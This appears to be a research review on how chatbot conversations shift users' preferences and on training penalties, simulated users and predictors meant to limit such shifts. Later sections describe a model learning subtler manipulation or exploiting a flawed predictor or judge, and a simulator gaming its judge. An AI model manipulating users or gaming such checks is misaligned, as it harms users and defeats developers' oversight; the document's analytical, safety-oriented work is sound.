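Changes in how much people want a chatbot's company may take weeks to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a relationship with the user.

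The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| Good mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | Grew |
| The model is more friend than tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
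| AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Measured at the end |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |

A single satisfaction score would mix together several outcomes that these results separate. People who used the warm versions enjoyed them less over the weeks but became sadder about stopping, and at the end they wanted AI companionship more than users of the cold versions did. Psychologists call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting". The two groups' emotional and social health didn't differ measurably after the month.

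The change in people's wish for future companionship is probably the closest thing to a preference shift in these experiments. But their beliefs changed too. Someone who comes to think of a chatbot as a conscious friend has a new reason to seek its company, even if she values friendship as she did before.

The effects peaked at moderate warmth and fell in the warmest version, so a developer can't assume that making a model a little less warm will reduce attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the peak. They also point out that developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when warm models have their biggest advantage. Training on those ratings would favour warmth that people later enjoy less.

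### Compared with whom?

These experiments all measure induced shifts, but against different baselines. The choice of baseline can substantially change how a shift is interpreted, as an experiment on emotional support shows.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of that choice. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person.

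The gap of nearly 25 points might suggest that chatbots quickly win people over. But most participants had preferred AI to begin with. The group sizes implied by the paper's statistical tests give these approximate shares:

| Partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 68% | 70% | +2 points |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% | −17 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. The chatbot users' answers barely changed from their starting point. The second question differed slightly from the first because it was about a future experience, but that is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

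After talking to a chatbot, participants also thought AI gave much better emotional support than they had expected, and after talking to a stranger, they found people less judgmental than they had expected. These new beliefs could change people's choice of confidant without any change in what they want from one.

In the stock study, Rahman and colleagues calculated how much participants' ratings moved in favour of the company the AI ranked first and against the one it ranked last. The movement was 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 without tailoring. Tailoring therefore caused almost no shift on this measure relative to the untailored model, although ratings moved a lot from their starting point with both versions. No group reconsidered its ratings without an AI, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 27 points the model caused.

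Two longer studies used baselines closer to everyday life. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do a daily task without AI. The five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked one group to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, and another to keep using AI as usual.

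| Study | Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | A task without AI | Using the chatbot in place of that task |
| *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* | AI as usual | Added social and emotional use |
| Shi and colleagues | A human stranger | Talking to AI in place of a person |
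| Rahman and colleagues, on values | A fixed AI text | Conversation, and the time it takes, beyond reading |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | Persuasion by conversation beyond persuasion by reading |
| Rahman and colleagues, on stocks | The same model without personal details | Tailoring alone |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the model | The model's manner, with the amount of use held equal |

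A result of zero means something different in each row. If a chatbot and a set of one-sided cards each move people by 10 points, the difference between them is zero, although both have changed people's minds. The unsteered model strengthened fewer opinions about supplements than the cards did, but that doesn't mean it weakened anyone's opinion.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics for a month, and the emotional-topics group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate study, the researchers had 1,506 people hold just one conversation and answer the same questions a month later. Compared with those people, the month of emotional conversations made no difference, while the month of political ones appeared to improve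 emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations. (The published confidence interval for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.) People weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, but the pattern suggests that the emotional-topics group did worse than the politics group because its conversations did little good, not because they did harm.

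A penalty that uses a colder chatbot as its baseline would not count any change that both versions cause. A regulator worried about people who confide in chatbots would therefore learn more by comparing chatbot use with a task that doesn't involve AI.

### How long the shifts last

The shift in reported values faded quickly. Participants in that experiment went on to a third dilemma without AI, in a phase that took about six minutes. By the end, the differences between the chatbot groups and the reading group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

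About a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the reading group, whose personal focus kept rising while the chatbot groups' scores fell. The chatbot users still scored somewhat higher on personal focus than they had at the start. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points for each model, so the study could have missed a smaller lasting shift.

Such a fast decline suggests that the conversation changed which values people had in mind without changing their broader priorities much. This temporary change can still matter to someone who makes a decision about a job during the conversation. But a penalty based on comparing a person's values before the chat with their values a minute after it would treat the temporary change like a lasting one.

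Other changes last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot told to shift their moral judgments. The chats shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The paper on stock rankings cites an experiment in which conversations tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted two months.

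A penalty on the size of the shift would count the conspiracy result against the chatbot, even though most people would welcome the change and be glad it lasted.

Nobody yet knows how long the effect on people's wish for AI companionship lasts. Kirk and colleagues measured it at the end of the four weeks, when people had only just stopped talking to the chatbot. The effect seems to depend on repeated contact. Among people who had a single conversation, those who talked to a warm version wanted companionship only 1.3 points more a month later, a difference that could easily be chance.

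### What usage records can show

In experiments, participants discuss assigned topics, usually for pay. Records of real conversations show what people choose to discuss with a chatbot, including problems that ethics boards would not let researchers create. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines such conversations for signs that a chatbot is distorting someone's view of the world or of what matters.

Under its criteria for "reality distortion", reviewers look for a chatbot that endorses conspiracy theories, invents statistics or claims to know what another person is feeling, and for a user who accepts such claims and builds on them. For "value judgment distortion", they look for a chatbot that passes confident moral judgments, tells users what they should care about or assesses someone's character when it could have helped users work out their own values.

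Records like these are useful for finding failures, since they can show how often chatbots behave in such ways, on which subjects, and whether users go along with it. But they can't show how much anybody changed. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot calls the sister toxic, and the woman agrees. She may have adopted the chatbot's view, she may have held it for years and described the quarrel accordingly, or she may have agreed only to be polite. The transcript would look the same in all three cases, and it doesn't show what she would have thought if the chatbot had answered differently.

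Trends over time are just as ambiguous. If flagged conversations became twice as common in a year, chatbots might have become more distorting, or people with more serious troubles might have started using them.

How often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics is also a poor guide to its influence. In the policy discussions that Akbulut and colleagues ran, 30.3% of the steered model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the unsteered model's, but both models changed people's opinions at about the same rate. Counting manipulative replies would have made the steered model look much more harmful and missed most of the unsteered model's influence.

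Researchers can learn more from transcripts by combining them with random assignment and surveys. Shi and colleagues did this in a study with OpenAI, which provided access to the conversations. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT about personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would talk to AI about personal issues and whether they would talk to a human about them. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when conversations turned personal.

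Everyone in that study used ChatGPT, so it shows how the topic matters but not how the same people would have changed without a chatbot. The study also randomly assigned only the topic. Participants chose how much to confide, and those who already found it easier to talk to a machine probably confided more.

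## Carrying the method over to language models

Experiments can measure how an existing chatbot changes people. To reduce unwanted changes during training, developers would have to predict them for versions that nobody has talked to yet, as Carroll and colleagues did for recommenders. Each part of their method needs a replacement for a system that writes text instead of choosing items.

| Part of the method | Recommender | Chatbot |
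|---|---|---|
| What the policy chooses | A slate from a fixed catalogue | Any text |
| What the user does | Clicks | Replies and ratings |
| Link between wants and behaviour | Choice model | Simulated user |
| Baseline | Random recommender | No conversation, neutral text or a reference model |

Open text gives the policy more ways to influence a user than a feed does. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a chatbot can write a new argument in response to a user's latest objection, infer a lot from what she tells it, and use what it remembers from one session in the next. They hypothesize that these features make its influence stronger than a feed's.

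The choice model doesn't carry over, because its logit formula divides by a sum over every item on the slate, and nobody can compute that sum over everything a person might type. Instead, a simulated user, usually another language model, writes the person's reply directly. Replies contain more information than clicks, but they can be misleading because people sometimes agree just to be polite.

Random words would be a useless baseline. The alternatives measure different things, as the comparison groups in the chatbot experiments did. A reference model is usually the version from before reinforcement learning, so the penalty would not cover any influence that version already had.

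### Reward minus predicted shift

The resulting objective is

E[R] − λ · E[d(θ_π, θ₀)],

where R is the reward for the conversation, θ_π is the user's predicted preferences after talking to the policy π, θ₀ is her predicted preferences under the baseline, d is a distance between them, and λ is the weight on the shift. Training would repeat these steps many times:

1. A simulated user with known starting preferences talks to the model.
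2. A reward model, trained on people's ratings, scores the conversation.
3. A predictor estimates what the user wants afterwards.
4. The program returns to the same starting point, runs the baseline and makes a second estimate.
5. It subtracts λ times the distance between the estimates from the reward, and adjusts the model.

Suppose a woman asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city. One answer would get a reward of 8 and raise the importance she gives to her career by 12 points out of 100, compared with the baseline. Another would get a reward of 7 and raise it by 2 points. The second answer scores higher if λ is above 0.1.

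As of October 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model with such a penalty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) defines a related measure, "belief misalignment", as how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a possibly deceptive statement. Because this measure compares beliefs with the truth, it needs no baseline, and a chatbot gets a better score when it corrects a mistake. But this doesn't work for a preference such as how much someone cares about her career, because there is no true answer to compare it with.

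Developers can also use simulated users to train a model to influence people, for example by making λ negative in the objective above, which would reward the preference shift. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses simulated users to train for persuasion, but warns that they can be biased, drift in their behaviour and react strongly to prompt wording.

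### Why staying close to a reference model isn't enough

Developers often already subtract a different penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), from the reward to keep a model close to its reference version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over text that the new model writes, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and reference models give to that text. It therefore measures how much the model's text has changed, which can differ greatly from how much the text affects a reader's preferences.

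Suppose the reference model ends its career advice with "take the job" half the time and "stay" half the time, and the new model always ends with "take the job". The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Another new model keeps the advice balanced but writes in a breezier style, which adds 0.05 to the divergence for each of 200 words, or 10 in total. The penalty for the change of style is over fourteen times larger, though the change of advice is far more likely to affect what the woman wants.

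An extremely strict limit on divergence from the reference model would work, because a model that writes exactly what the reference model writes has the same effects. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence over a whole conversation is K, the probability of any outcome for the user can differ by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.69, the difference can be as large as 59 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than 5 points, K would have to be at most 0.005, which leaves the model almost no room to improve.

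*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same weakness in other long tasks, where a small change in a system's action at one moment can make a bad state much more likely later. In its five test environments, penalizing changes in the states a system reached worked consistently better than penalizing changes in its actions. If the state includes the user's preferences, a penalty on changes in state is close to a penalty on preference shifts.

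However, such a penalty can block improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested four small simulated worlds in which a system could exploit a flawed reward. It looked for a penalty weight under which a good policy would score higher than both the cautious starting policy and the exploitative one. With KL divergence as the distance, two of the worlds had no such weight in any of ten runs. A tutor would face a similar problem if good teaching changed pupils as much as manipulation did.

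### Simulated users that resemble real ones

A user simulator for this purpose has to track what a person wants as well as how she writes. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to describe a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating before it writes her reply. Penalizing preference shifts requires separating values from beliefs and emotions in this way.

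A language model judged how well the replies matched what the real people had written. The simulator beat the best alternatives by 16.3% on average, but its average score was only 13.2 out of 100. On conversations with AI assistants, it scored 6.1, against 5.8 for the best alternative. People judged the simulator more favorably in a test with 111 participants. The paper gives two figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for what appears to be the same result, the share who found its reply at least mostly similar to their own.

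The judge also inferred the real people's values from their writing, without any statement from them to check the inferences against. A simulator that describes someone's current values well may still be wrong about how a conversation would change those values.

A more capable model doesn't automatically simulate users better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found that GPT-5 was little better than a much smaller model at writing replies that a judge took for a real user's. GPT-5's replies tended to be long and heavily hedged, like an assistant's.

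Simulators can also be less accurate for some groups than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If simulators also predicted these users' preference shifts less accurately, a penalty based on those predictions would protect them less reliably.

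### When the simulator already knows the ending

Developers often train a user simulator on old conversations labelled by outcome, such as "the user ended up frustrated". *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this causes look-ahead bias. The label depends partly on what the old assistant did, so a simulator given the "frustrated" label may act frustrated even when a new assistant is excellent.

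In one example, customers buy product A 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it, and product B 20% of the time when it recommends that. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator that draws its labels from those records will predict a 50% purchase rate for a new assistant that recommends only product A, rather than 80%.

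By the same reasoning, it would predict 50% for an assistant that recommends only the worse one. The predicted difference between the two assistants is zero, while the real difference is 60 points. A preference-shift penalty is calculated from this kind of difference, so the error would make it useless. If the label were "became a conspiracy believer", the simulated user would convert equally often under the policy and the baseline, and the penalty would be zero.

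Tennenholtz and colleagues also found too little variety among simulated users when developers only prompt the simulator with a description of a user. Their measure of variety, the entropy of scores for how closely each user fitted a psychological profile, was 1.10 for real people and 0.64 for simulated users. Such a simulator could leave out unusually suggestible people, whom it is most important for a penalty to cover.

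To fix look-ahead bias, the researchers recommend describing only traits that users had before the conversation, or updating a user's state at each turn from what has happened so far. Giving the simulator a description of the new assistant also helps. They tested a simulator on four unfamiliar shopping assistants, using both turn-by-turn states and descriptions of the assistants. In the longest conversations, the variance in how much simulated users wrote was within 7% of the real variance, whereas the standard simulator's was about seven times too large. Nobody has shown that the same fixes also make predictions of preference shifts accurate.

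### How well models predict a change of belief

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well language models predict real changes of belief. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK talk with GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

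| Predictor | Correlation with the real change | Share of variance | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 21% | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 19% | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 17% | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15% | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| Always "no change" | None | None | 15.7 | Not reported |

The abstract rounds the correlations to between 0.3 and 0.5, which would mean the predictions explain 9% to 25% of the variance. The predictions contain information about who changed and in which direction, but they predict the size of the change poorly. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, so predicting "no change" for everyone would give an average error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o clearly did better. Rescaling the other models' predictions would probably help, since they correlate with the real changes.

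Adding each person's age, job, personality and values made little difference. All four predictors are old, and newer models may do better. But these predictors had the advantage of using the real person's replies. In training, a simulated user would write the replies, so the simulator's errors would add to the predictor's. The study also measured beliefs a few minutes apart, and a preference that changes over months is probably harder to predict.

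### Training against a flawed predictor

A constant bias in the predictor would do little harm, because the penalty compares two predictions. If the predictor adds 3 points to every final rating, the gap between the policy and the baseline stays the same. Errors that depend on the wording are more dangerous, because training can steer the policy toward wording for which the predictions are wrong.

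Suppose 100 possible replies would each move a user by 10 points, and the predictor's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 predictions will typically be about −2.5, so at least one reply will probably look almost harmless. Training favours that reply even though its real effect is the same as that of the others. The learned user model in the 2022 recommender experiment had errors of this kind and overrated the policies that manipulated users most.

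Results from Shen and colleagues suggest where a language model might find such errors. GPT-4o predicted changes best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot used personal details to pursue a harmful goal. When the chatbot used the same kind of details for a beneficial goal, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. The researchers suspect that blatant influence is easier to predict. If so, a penalty could teach a model to replace flattery and false urgency with subtler methods that work as well. The model might also learn to make simulated users say that their views haven't changed, even if they have.

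Training against a language-model judge has already gone wrong in a similar way. In early runs by Wang and colleagues, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real person's. In response, the researchers capped the reward at 5 on the judge's 1-to-7 scale, so that higher scores brought no extra reward. They also used a different model as the judge in their final evaluation.

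A developer could similarly stop lowering the penalty once the predicted shift is within the margin of error, and test the finished model with a predictor not used in training. Using the highest estimate from several predictors would help as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Real people would still have to check the result, and their reactions could improve the predictors for the next round.

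### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose hard limits instead of a penalty, so that no amount of reward can offset a shift that exceeds them. Their Constructive Alignment treats preferences as four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. It limits later regret and conflict between the layers, and also has a rule called bounded influence.

To measure conflict, they suggest comparing what the person would do under each layer. If her immediate wants favour watching videos over studying by 90% to 10%, and her goals favour the reverse, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of their suggested measures, is about 0.37. With a total allowance of 2 and no discounting, a conversation could continue at this level of conflict for five turns. But a chatbot could also reduce the conflict by talking her out of studying.

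Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the policy with those under a baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

The rule limits the total shift, Σₜ Δ(t), to a budget B and the shift at each step, Δ(t), to δ. Suppose B is 60 points over twelve weekly sessions and δ is 10. A chatbot that keeps a user 6 points from the baseline throughout uses 72 points and breaks the rule. If it instead keeps the user 10 points away for five sessions and the user then returns to the baseline, it uses 50 points and passes. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes more than brief ones.

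Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit how fast someone changes, but as written it limits how far she is from the baseline at any time. If the cap is 10 points, a sudden jump of 10 points is allowed, while a gap that grows by 1 point per session exceeds the cap in the eleventh session. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap changes from one step to the next.

The formula also averages preferences before comparing them, so equal and opposite shifts cancel. If everyone would stay at 50 under the baseline, and a chatbot moves half of its users to 80 and the other half to 20, the average is still 50 and Δ is zero. Shifts may partly cancel in real conversations too. In the study by Shen and colleagues, individual ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but the reported effect size implies a net movement of only about 3 points. Some of the individual movement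 is probably noise, since people rarely give the same rating twice.

Comparing whole distributions would detect the split from 50 to 20 and 80, but it would miss a case where half of the users start at 20, half at 80, and the two groups swap places. The better measure is the average of each person's gap, which is 30 points in the first case and 60 in the second. A simulator can calculate it by running both conversations with the same simulated user, which no experiment with real people can do. Li and colleagues add that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, so developers would also want to see the largest gaps.

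### Tutoring and therapy

Li and colleagues also note that people often ask for advice because they want their beliefs or actions to change. This is most obvious in tutoring and therapy.

For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would stay at 20 out of 100 without lessons, reach 50 with a human tutor and reach 55 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor's shift is 35 points measured against no lessons, but 5 measured against the human tutor. The human baseline is sensible if the aim is to stop AI tutors from having unusual effects. But an AI tutor that raised the pupil's interest to 80 would incur the same penalty as one that left it at 20, because both results are 30 points from the baseline. A developer who wants better teaching would have to penalize only the shortfall, or only changes outside the lesson's purpose.

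Teaching also changes preferences by correcting mistakes. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes their preferences. Another of their rules requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences not grow over time. A tutor that corrects a serious error easily satisfies this rule, but the correction might use up most of its influence budget.

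In therapy, the client can say in advance what she wants to change. If she wants to stop fearing flights, the penalty could exempt changes in that fear and still cover changes in her reliance on the chatbot or her trust in her family. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for problems such as addiction. The exemptions would need regular updates, because goals change during therapy. Someone who came for help with sleep may realize that she wants to leave her marriage. While her wishes are unclear, Kanwal and Tran would have the system favour responses that keep her options open.

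### Written rules against manipulation

Developers can also tell a model which kinds of influence to avoid. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both reject manipulating users. Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments.

Rules like these apply the process criterion from the philosophical debate. They need no baseline and no forecast of anyone's preferences, and they allow a tutor to make a pupil love mathematics through good explanations. They are probably more practical for a general chatbot, since no developer could list in advance every change its users might welcome.

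But a model can follow such rules and still change people a lot. Akbulut and colleagues told one Gemini model not to deceive anyone and another to manipulate, and the two changed opinions on public policy about equally often.

Checking text for manipulation won't reveal such effects. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations on nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. They stress that the tools may still be good at detecting manipulative language, which is a different task.

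Developers who enforce rules during training often use a language model to judge whether the text complies, and the model being trained can learn to exploit that judge's errors too. A developer could still train on the rules and then measure preference shifts in a randomized trial with real people before release. The trial would be slower and more expensive than using a predictor, but the model couldn't learn to exploit a predictor's errors because its training wouldn't use one.
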